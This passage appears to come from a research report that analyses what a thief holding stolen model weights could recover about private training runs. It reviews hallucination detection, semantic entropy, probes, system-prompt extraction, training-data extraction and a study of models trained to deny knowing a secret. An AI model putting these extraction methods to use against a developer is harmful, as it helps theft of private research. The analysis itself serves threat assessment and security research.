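This is the most direct published evidence on recall of single results, and it is weak. Even if the model gave a number for all 14 papers, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). Holtdirk and colleagues don't report how many replies contained a usable number. The prompt also asked for several quantities, including the type of test, its value and the sample size, and an error in any of them could spoil the conversion to Cohen's d. A window of 0.20 either way is wide enough that crude guesses should sometimes fall within it, so the score of zero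 may partly reflect replies of "unknown" or failed conversions.

The model was more cautious than DeepSeek-V3 had been about Adam Kalai's birthday, since it did not claim to know the other 166 papers. But its "yes" did not reliably mean that it remembered the number. A model can recognise a paper without remembering its results, and a stolen model might likewise recognise the name of a training run without remembering its score.

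When Opus 4.7 reanalyzed the data, it came within 0.05 of the published effect size in 24% of the studies that gave a usable result, and within 0.20 in 50%. It reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original paper in 80%. For these studies, redoing the analysis was a much better way to get the effect size than asking the model for it. A thief who lacks the developer's data and code can't redo the analysis.

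### Statements about itself

The examples so far involve text that the model saw in training. A thief might also ask a stolen model about itself, such as what kind of training produced its habits. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves fitted other models almost as well. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour better (0.35) than that model's own prediction did (0.24).

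Frontier models described themselves no more accurately than smaller models did, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic AI agent. On tests where a high rate of some behaviour is harmful, they estimated their own rate 0.15 lower on average. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

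Other researchers have found more self-knowledge. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how training affects models' reports about themselves, reviews work in which models accurately described behaviours that fine-tuning had given them. It also cites a finding that models can learn to predict properties of their own responses, such as whether a reply would be sycophantic, at rates well above chance. The review concludes that self-reports are more than confabulation. Blandfort and Pawar's test is stricter in that it checks whether an answer is specific to the model giving it. When they fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict it, but the gains were narrow, and the fine-tuning changed the behaviour the models were predicting.

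None of this research concerns training recipes. A tendency to flatter users shows up each time a model responds, but a learning rate is a setting in the program that trained the model. These studies give no evidence that a model can detect such a setting by examining itself. If a stolen model states its learning rate correctly, it probably either learned the value from a document in its training data or guessed it. The self-prediction results suggest that a model without such a document will describe how developers usually train models and present this as an account of its own training.

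### Design documents and log entries

The evidence for recall is strongest for prose that appeared many times in a model's training data. The closest equivalent in a developer's records is a design document for a major model, with drafts, reviews and summaries that repeat its main points. If all of these were in the training data, a thief could reasonably expect to recover the gist of the argument and perhaps long passages. The soul document and the audit of well-known papers both support this, though neither involved private research.

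No study described here shows a model correctly recalling a single number from a single log. But the failures come from one small test of social science papers and from altered figures in maths exercises, so they can't establish that a stolen model would get such numbers wrong.

Repetition probably affects recall more than whether the detail is a number. Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced a polynomial exactly, and Wei and colleagues' models learned the details of invented biographies that they had seen often enough. A peak learning rate that appears in dozens of internal memos may therefore be easier to recall than an argument that one researcher made once. The results of ablation experiments could save a thief the most computing time, but a model is least likely to have seen them often, since a developer may record hundreds and discuss only a few.

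## Does asking again separate memory from invention?

A thief without the developer's records can still ask a stolen model the same question many times and measure how closely the answers agree, which is called sampling consistency. Richard Weiss did this with the soul document, regenerating it ten times and finding only one difference. The check is easy to run because it needs only the model.

Answers can differ because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one, which researchers call greedy decoding.

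Suppose a thief asks for a test score that could plausibly take 1,000 values. If the model learned the score, it should put most of the probability on one value, and nearly every sample will give that value. If the model learned nothing about the run and gives all 1,000 values equal probability, the chance that ten samples all match is 1 in 10²⁷. Under that assumption, agreement would be very strong evidence that the model learned something.

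Agreement between samples is weaker evidence of recall when a question has few plausible answers. If the thief asks whether the team used a certain technique, and a model that is only guessing gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, ten samples will all agree about 0.2% of the time. If the guessing model gives "yes" a 90% probability, they will all agree about 35% of the time.

### Grouping answers by meaning

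Ten answers can give the same batch size (the number of training examples processed before each weight update) in ten different wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed a way to measure agreement in meaning instead of wording in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

They begin by sampling ten answers to a question at temperature 1. Next they sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group when the question asks for the capital of France. In the experiments, another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgements. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread:

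SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The main version of the method calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the sampled answers. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

In an invented example, a thief asks a stolen model ten times for the batch size of a named run.

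| Meaning of the answer | Answers out of ten | Share p | −p ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 sequences | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| 2,048 sequences | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 8,192 sequences | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same batch size, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each gave a different one. A measure based on exact wording would also give 2.30 if all ten answers gave 4,096 but each was worded differently.

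The thief must still decide whether 0.90 is low enough to trust the most common answer. Researchers can set a cut-off using questions whose answers they know, and a thief could do the same with public facts. But that cut-off may not work for hyperparameters, and the thief has no private facts to test it on.

Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe asking a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable invention. The same mistake can easily happen with training settings. A batch of 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens each is also a batch of about 8.4 million tokens, but a program can't match the two answers without the sequence length. The question may also have more than one right answer. If the team doubled the batch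 size halfway through the run, a model that had learned both values could alternate between them.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a framework from the Canadian bank CIBC, recommend asking about one fact at a time, because an answer containing several facts mixes the uncertainty about all of them. They also warn that too much randomness in sampling inflates the entropy, while too little can hide real inconsistency. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing hallucination detectors, still includes semantic entropy with the original grouping rule and formula, but uses a different model to judge whether answers imply each other.

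### Results on public facts

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) was an early test of the idea that a model's invented statements vary more than its remembered ones. It needs neither the model's probabilities nor a database of facts. On 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, it beat the methods it was compared with at picking out false sentences and at ranking passages by accuracy. It took a lot of computation because each passage needed many samples.

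Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school maths. Two of the sets normally include a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld it, so the models had to rely on what they learned in training, as a stolen model would.

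Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, against 0.691 for entropy calculated from exact wording. Semantic entropy's score varied little between model families or sizes. An AUROC of 0.790 means a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more reliable than a randomly chosen right one about one time in five.

Farquhar and colleagues consider 0.790 a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations in the narrow sense of wrong answers that vary between samples. Their tests also counted errors the method does not target, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. But a thief has to catch every kind of false statement, so in the theft case 0.790 is the more relevant figure and should not be treated as a lower bound.

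A second experiment was closer to that case. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online, and the researchers labelled 150 factual claims from the biographies as true or false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The facts were obscure, as most details of a training run would be, but they were public, and other websites probably repeated some of them.

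Asking a model the same question again may add little to what one answer already shows. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) scored answers by how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote them. Across ten models and eight sets of public questions, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples. The models were open ones with up to 13 billion parameters and several of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. A thief who holds the weights can read the token probabilities directly, so they can measure the model's uncertainty without asking again, and asking again probably wouldn't give an independent measure.

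### Recovering hidden prompts

Agreement has worked better for identifying text that a model copies from its input. Many companies keep their products' system prompts secret. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested whether outsiders could recover such prompts and tell a real one from one the model invented. They used prompts they already had, so they could check the results.

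Researchers made up to 105 attempts to extract each prompt from 11 models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2. A model can easily invent a plausible prompt, so they needed a way to pick out the genuine extractions. They reasoned that extractions that agreed with each other were less likely to be invented. They trained a small classifier on 16,000 extractions of known prompts to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. They used the extraction with the highest estimate as their final guess.

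They counted a guess as approximately right if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By this standard, they recovered between 68% and 95% of prompts, depending on the model. Precision was above 90% on every set of prompts for all the models they plotted except Alpaca-7B, the weakest, where it was 80%. Precision changed little when they made the classifier's cut-off stricter or looser.

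Much of the precision in these figures came from the high base rate. Even without a check, 68% to 95% of the final guesses were approximately right. A check that works equally well is much less precise when most claims are invented, as the earlier example of 1,000 claims showed. No one has published the base rate for a stolen model's statements about its training, and it may be low for details that few documents record.

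A system message is in the model's context window, the text it processes along with the user's question, so the model can copy any part of it on every attempt. A training recipe has to come from the weights, where training has blended it with millions of other documents. When copying fails, the model tends to refuse or produce varied text, but when recall fails, it can give the same typical value for that kind of question every time.

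The classifier was also trained on examples with known answers. A thief could train a similar one on public facts the model has learned, but it might not work on private facts.

Even when the model had a prompt to copy, agreement between extractions did not always show whether the text was accurate. Zhang and colleagues extracted a system message from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and compared it with a version that an Anthropic employee had published. Several extractions agreed, but all lacked three sentences of the published text and contained one extra sentence. The researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime, but they couldn't confirm this because agreement shows only that the model gives the same text repeatedly.

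### False answers that repeat

Sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. They measured how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions.

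The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse, when they were the same across samples. This is largely true by definition, since a method that relies on disagreement can't detect wrong answers that all agree.

Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models. A stolen frontier model would probably be much larger than any of these, so applying the trend to it is an extrapolation.

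Different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model is therefore a useful check on public facts. It is much less useful for private records, because a model that never saw them would disagree with the stolen model's true answers as well as its false ones.

Some repeated errors occur even when a model has learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then changed the framing, for example by adding an introduction from a child who wanted help with a school project, and some of the answers became wrong. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and for each measure set the cut-off that best separated right answers from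 wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

Among the tested filters that withhold answers when a model seems uncertain, the one based on how much sampled answers varied let through the most errors. Models tuned to follow instructions were more often confidently wrong than the base models they came from. With Mistral, about 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. A developer's internal research assistant would normally be instruction-tuned, so its certainty would probably be a poor guide to whether its answers are correct.

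Changing the wording of a question catches some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty with semantic entropy and compared the confident errors that appeared under two framings. Of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one framing, 7% to 27% did so under both, depending on the model. Random sets of errors overlapped by 3% to 11%, so the repeated mistakes were not just noise. But most confident errors under one framing were not confident errors under the other, so asking in different words is probably a better test than asking the same question again.

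Rewording a prompt can also make a model get wrong something it remembers correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a related study by some of the same researchers, also used questions that a model had answered correctly every time. Depending on the model and the new prompt, 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong. Even prompts that only asked for accuracy caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. If a stolen model gives different learning rates in response to two wordings of the same question, one of them may still be right.

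In the same study, asking again rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers asked three models about 47,000 questions, six times each. The models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to fewer than 6% of the questions. In one set of everyday questions, they never gave a right answer to 60% to 64% of them. A majority vote among the answers can help only with the few mixed cases.

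Both studies mainly examined errors that models made despite having learned the answer. *HACK* also describes an "uninformed guess", in which a model never learned the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty, possibly because it memorised false information or is making up something plausible. Uninformed guesses matter most for run-specific details missing from the training data, but neither study's main experiments measured how often they occur.

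### Long recipes and chains of invention

A thief will often want a whole recipe rather than a single setting. A model that recites a recipe builds each statement on the ones before it. Chakrabarti (2026) examined how false statements follow one another in long answers in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint. He had models answer questions at length, split the answers into claims, and checked each claim against web sources.

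In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported. Compared with a supported claim, it multiplied that risk by 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. Larger models started fewer chains of errors. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the largest. At 1.71 times that 29%, the largest model would invent about half of the claims that follow an invention.

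Difficult topics might explain part of this, since they could make a model fail several times in a row without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti restricted one analysis to answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. He also used a stronger model to guide how models chose their tokens, which cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. This suggests that earlier errors cause some of the later ones. But the stronger model may also have passed on some of its own knowledge, although he designed the adjustment to keep the average gap between the two models fixed.

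The preprint's claim that larger models are less reliable needs care, because what grew with size was the relative rise in the error rate over the course of an answer. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B's error rate rose by 153%, from 11% to about 28%, while the smallest model's rose by only 14%, from 63% to about 72%. The larger model was still much more accurate at the end.

Semantic entropy was a poorer guide to later errors in a sequence. In the four models Chakrabarti tested, it was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a sequence. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). This is a single-author study of small models, and other researchers have had little time to check it, but the results fit an earlier finding, cited in *HACK*, that models can elaborate on a mistake once they have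 made it.

Suppose a stolen model correctly states that a run used 8.4 trillion tokens, then invents a batch size of 8.4 million tokens. If the thief next asks for the number of training steps, the model can divide the first number by the second and answer one million. It will give that answer in every sample, and the answer will fit the rest of the recipe. But if the real batch was half as large, the run took two million steps. Consistent settings are therefore weak evidence of memory, because a model that continues from its own invention will also produce them.

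Samples that continue from the same partly written recipe all inherit its mistakes. If each sample starts afresh instead, the invented batch size can change, and the number of steps will change with it. This is probably why the ten regenerations of the soul document were convincing, since a series of invented details would have had to come out the same way across 14,000 tokens each time.

Continuing from existing text can also help a model recall something real, as it did with Wei and colleagues' invented biographies. In the same way, a correct opening could lead a stolen model to the rest of a true document, and a false one could lead it further away. The thief would see a fluent, consistent recipe either way.

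Small error rates also add up over a long recipe. If 29% of the claims that follow a supported claim were false, as in the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of 20 correct claims in a row would be about 0.1%. At a 5% rate, the chance would be about 36%. A thief can use a recipe with mistakes only after finding out which parts are wrong.

### Agreement without memory

Many recipe details follow conventions that every large model has learned from public papers. A model that knows nothing about a particular run may therefore give the same answer every time by naming the usual choice. Repeated answers are stronger evidence of memory when a guessing model would rarely agree with itself.

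Suppose a model without private memory gives the most common answer with the probability shown below, and a model with a real memory gives the right answer in all ten samples 95% of the time. The last column divides 95% by the chance that the guessing model gives the most common answer all ten times. The result is the factor by which ten matching samples raise the odds that the model has a real memory.

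| Detail | Probability of the most common answer | Chance that ten samples all give it | Increase in the odds of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser | 95% | 60% | 1.6 times |
| Peak learning rate | 40% | 0.01% | About 9,000 times |

Ten identical answers about the optimiser barely change the odds. Ten identical answers about the learning rate would be near-proof of recall only if a guessing model spread its answers as widely as developers do. Sampling at a lower temperature narrows that spread. If the four learning rates have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, as in the earlier example of a developer's habits, sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the most common one to 53%. The chance of ten identical answers then rises about 18-fold, to 0.19%. Instruction tuning may concentrate the answers further.

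Self-consistent errors limit what repeated sampling can prove. Suppose that, on 5% of the questions where the model learned nothing, it gives one fixed answer, perhaps because it has confused the run with another. Ten identical answers can then raise the odds of memory by at most 19 times (95% divided by 5%). A thousand would do no better, so a thief can't make up for a poor test by running it more often. If 10% of the model's claims were genuine memories before the test, about 68% of the claims that passed would be genuine. The 5% is an illustrative figure, and nobody has measured the real one for questions about training runs.

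A model that consistently gives the conventional answer may be right, since developers often make the usual choice. But if its developer made an unusual choice and the model learned little about it, the model could give the same answer just as consistently.

A consistent answer is more informative when it is unconventional, because a guessing model would rarely repeat it. For example, if ten separate samples all gave an odd warm-up length of 3,700 steps for a named run, general knowledge would be unlikely to explain it. The number could still come from a public paper about another model, or from a different run by the same developer. Putting the same question to a control model trained without the private material would help rule out the public paper, but not the other run.

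## Do the model's probabilities and internal activations show which claims are real?

A thief who holds a model's weights can inspect the calculation behind its text, while a person who chats with the model sees only the text. For each token, the model computes activations, long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and converts the last of them into probabilities for the next token. The thief can also calculate the probability of a sentence the model did not write, such as the same claim with a different learning rate, whereas repeated sampling shows only the answers that happen to come up.

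### Token probability

The probability a model assigns to its answer is the easiest signal to obtain, because the model already computes it. This probability should be high if the model has learned the fact.

But most tokens in an answer carry no information about the fact. In "the peak learning rate was 0.0003", the question and grammar determine nearly every word before the number. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested several signals on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using ten sets of questions. For one Mistral model on a set of trivia questions, the average token score over the whole answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60. Using the lowest score among only the tokens that stated the answer raised the AUROC to 0.75.

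A high probability is weak evidence that the model remembers a detail when that detail is conventional, because a model that remembers nothing about a training run may still assign a high probability to AdamW as the optimiser. Agreement between samples is weak evidence for the same reason.

### Calibration

AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks claims. A calibrated probability would be much more useful to a thief. If a model were calibrated on facts about its own training, 90% of the claims it gave a probability of 0.9 would be true. The thief could then set a cut-off to get the precision they wanted, without knowing the base rate.

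Kalai and Vempala's work gives a reason to expect rough calibration after pretraining. But calibration is an average over many questions, so a model could be overconfident about training runs and underconfident about films and still be calibrated overall.

Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, also weakens the case for using the model's probabilities to tell which claims are real. Simhi and colleagues' comparison of two Mistral models suggests this, but it covers only wrong answers, so it shows the direction of the change and not how far the probabilities are from the true chances.

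A thief could try to correct for this by checking how often the model is right about public facts at each level of probability. Suppose the model answers 800 of 1,000 public questions correctly, and a cut-off accepts 600 of the right answers and 32 of the 200 wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted answers are right. If only 100 of 1,000 claims about private runs are genuine, and the cut-off accepts the same shares of genuine and false claims, it will accept 75 genuine claims and 144 false ones, so only 34% of the accepted claims will be genuine. The correction works only if the model knows private facts about as often as public ones.

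Post-training can also hide what a model remembers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered thousands of passages of training text from ChatGPT (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). They then took the 1,000 longest, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked it to continue. It completed only 3.5% of them, although it had produced all of them before. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. So if a chat model fails to give a detail, or assigns it a low probability, that is only weak evidence that the weights don't contain it.

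### Asking the model whether it knows

A thief could also ask the model to judge its own knowledge and read the probability it gives to "yes". Kadavath and colleagues studied two versions of this in 2022, which Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) describe in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. In P(True), the model judges an answer it has already written, and in P(IK), short for "I know", it predicts before answering whether it knows the answer. When Orgad and colleagues tried P(True) on the Mistral model's trivia answers, the best version had an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as the lowest answer-token score.

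Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested larger models. They asked trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether the model knew the answer to each. A model that answers nearly everything correctly can look self-aware just by claiming to know everything, so they used a measure that corrects for this:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

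The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model had claimed to know, and the false alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model is guessing, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate.

| Model | Correct answers | d′ | Correct when it claimed to know | The same, if it could answer only 10% |
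| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 0.94 | 88% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0.68 | 93% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.95 | 96% | 15% |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures, assuming that each model would claim to know the same shares of answerable and unanswerable questions as it did in the trivia test. A "yes" would then raise the chance that an answer is right from 10% to between 11% and 15%. All three models claimed to know the answers to most of the questions they got wrong.

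Training can make a model better at judging whether it knows an answer. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. A copy earned two points for a correct answer it had claimed to know, one for any answer it had claimed not to know, whether right or wrong, and none for a wrong answer it had claimed to know. Small open models trained this way reached a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.0, up from between 0.04 and 0.64. In three sizes of Qwen2.5, the model's confidence in "yes" had an AUROC of about 0.75 after training.

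One of their experiments resembles the theft case. They taught the smallest Qwen model facts about invented events, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from 1.5% to 51.6%. The model was poor at telling which of these facts it had learned (d′ of 0.20). After the self-knowledge training, which used only ordinary trivia, d′ rose to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that the model was drawing on its own knowledge of the new facts.

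Their other figures make this result less convincing. The share of questions on which the model's self-report matched its performance fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. Since the model now answered 51.1% correctly, it would have scored 48.9% by claiming to know nothing. It probably did claim to know almost nothing, so the higher d′ would rest on very few "yes" answers.

Yang and colleagues trained models to judge whether they could solve a problem or should pass it to a stronger system. A model may be better or worse at judging its memory than its ability. On maths problems with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning produced the best judgements, scoring 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights both decisions equally. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, and semantic entropy from five answers scored 0.75. The compute-intensive training therefore gained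 little over the lowest token probability, which anyone with the weights can read without extra training.

When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models simply to output the correct decision, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning avoided this loss. A thief who chose a poor method for training a stolen model to report what it knows might erase some of the knowledge they were asking about.

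### Probes for truth

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether an answer is right. To train one, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, along with the activations from when the model wrote them, and the probe learns which patterns accompany errors.

Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe on the last of those tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 on the Mistral model's trivia answers, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on token scores. When they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The activations can carry information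 about the right answer even when the model usually outputs a wrong one.

A thief would have to train the probe on public facts and apply it to private ones, so the probe is useful only if it works on new subjects. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten sets of questions and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the token scores, which need no training. The exceptions were sets that require similar skills, and probes trained on one kind of factual question carried over to others. Recalling a run's settings is probably closer to answering trivia than to solving maths problems, which improves the thief's chances.

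*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) confirms that probes trained on one dataset often fail on another, but reports that probes trained on many datasets generalise better, and presents this as evidence that models have a shared representation of truth. This result matters more for the theft case than the failures of single-dataset probes, because a thief could collect many kinds of public facts. Neither study measured how well a probe works on facts that appear only in private records.

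Probes are weakest on errors the model repeats. Orgad and colleagues asked each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes identified questions that would get many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. The range fell to 0.59 to 0.67 for questions the model answered with the same wrong answer at least half the time. Repeated sampling also has trouble with these errors, so combining the two methods would help less than their separate scores suggest.

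### Probes on long answers

A stolen model would describe a recipe in a long answer that mixes true and false details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long answers.

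To get training labels for the probes, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail and judge whether it was invented. A human checker agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 50. In another test, the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, and the procedure caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Both the probes' training and the AUROC figures depend on these imperfect labels.

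The researchers also counted a detail as invented if the web had too little information to decide. That is reasonable for public subjects, but it would count every true detail in a developer's private records as invented. A thief could not label private claims this way and would again have to train on public subjects.

Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones. A probe that a thief trained on short trivia answers would therefore be less reliable when the model wrote out a whole recipe.

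Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one model could detect inventions in text written by another, which they see as evidence that probes capture general patterns of hallucination. A probe can therefore succeed without access to the memory of the model that wrote the text. It may be using what the model reading the text knows about the subject, or the way invented details tend to look. Knowledge of the subject would still help with private facts if the stolen model had learned them, but appearance would not, because an invented learning rate looks just like a real one.

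Obeso and colleagues cite research by Ferrando and colleagues, and by Lindsey and colleagues, which found directions in a model's activations that correspond to whether it recognises a given person or thing. Changing the activity along these directions affects whether the model answers or declines. A thief might be able to use such a signal to tell whether a codename belongs to a real run. The signal would be weaker evidence about the run's settings, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognised some published papers without recalling their results.

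Activations can also reveal a fact that a model was trained to conceal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A smaller auditor model then tried to guess the secret. Information from inside the secret-keeping model raised the auditor's success rate in most settings, but the best methods that used only the model's outputs did better. The same kind of information from a model without the secret helped little or not at all.

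This evidence only partly applies to theft. The researchers planted each secret in a single round of fine-tuning, told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and could check the auditor's guess. Internal signals sometimes pointed to both genders. A thief who found hints of two learning rates would have no way to tell which one the developer used.

### Likelihood tests for verbatim text

Researchers who extract training data use probabilities to judge whole passages. They measure how surprising a passage is to the model, as its log-perplexity:

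log-perplexity = −Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit to the passage's total, and a token with a probability of one adds nothing. A memorised passage should have a low total for its length.

Some passages have a low total for other reasons. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that many of the passages GPT-2 found most likely were repetitive, such as one short sentence over and over. The remedy was to divide the model's perplexity by the size of the passage after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Zlib shrinks repetitive text a lot, so a passage that has low perplexity but stays large after compression is a better candidate for memorised text.

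Nasr and colleagues applied this ratio to ChatGPT's output and claimed that it identifies memorised text with high precision, but their published numbers don't support this. At the lowest cut-off, precision was just above 30% when they searched the web for the passages by hand, and 15% when they looked for exact matches in a nine-terabyte collection of text. Of the 494 outputs they checked by hand, 150 (30%) appeared on the web and 70 (14%) in the collection. If the precision figures come from this sample, as they seem to, accepting every output would have been about as precise.

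The model's outputs were more reliable when they contained personal details. Of the outputs that included something resembling a phone number, an email address or other personal detail, 85.8% contained genuine details from the collection. A thief can't expect the same rate when asking the model about a training run's settings, because Nasr and colleagues had first pushed ChatGPT out of its chat style and into reproducing raw text.

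A model can also merge memorised passages, as ChatGPT sometimes did with the wording of two software licences. If a stolen model merged two genuine settings files in the same way, each half would pass a likelihood test, but the merged file would describe a training run that never took place.

Settings files are also a hard case because those with standard options are predictable to any model that has seen enough code, even though zlib may find little repetition in them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) warns that tests based only on perplexity produce many false positives, because they flag simple, predictable text that was never in the training data. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) instead divides a large model's perplexity by a small model's to find memorised code when the training data are unavailable. It also points out that averaging can hide a memorised fragment if the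 text around it is new.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes testing whether a text was in the training data as extremely hard when a large model has seen trillions of tokens only once. It adds that small changes to the weights can disrupt tests based on perplexity. Post-training changes the weights, so these tests may give different results on a stolen assistant than on its base model.

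Long passages suit these tests because the evidence adds up from token to token. The table shows, with invented probabilities, how much less surprising each text could become if a model remembered it perfectly.

| Text | Probability without any memory of the run | Most that memory could remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passage of 50 tokens, at 2 bits each | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |
| A four-digit test score, all values equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
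| A learning rate that 40% of runs use | 40% | 1.3 bits |
| An optimiser that 95% of runs use | 95% | 0.07 bits |

If the evidence amounts to 100 bits, a thief can misjudge how predictable the passage was and still reach the right conclusion, but a small misjudgement is enough to cancel 1.3 bits. Compressing a four-digit number with zlib can't supply an estimate of how predictable it is, because zlib adds a few bytes of its own to everything it compresses, which makes the output longer than the number itself.

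### Ranking a number against its alternatives

Carlini and colleagues designed a test for single secrets in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They pointed out that any good model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" more likely than "correct horse battery staple", whichever of the two it saw in training. A fair test has to compare a secret with similar alternatives. The tester therefore plants a random secret, called a canary, in the training data, and later ranks it by probability against the other secrets that could have taken its place:

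exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

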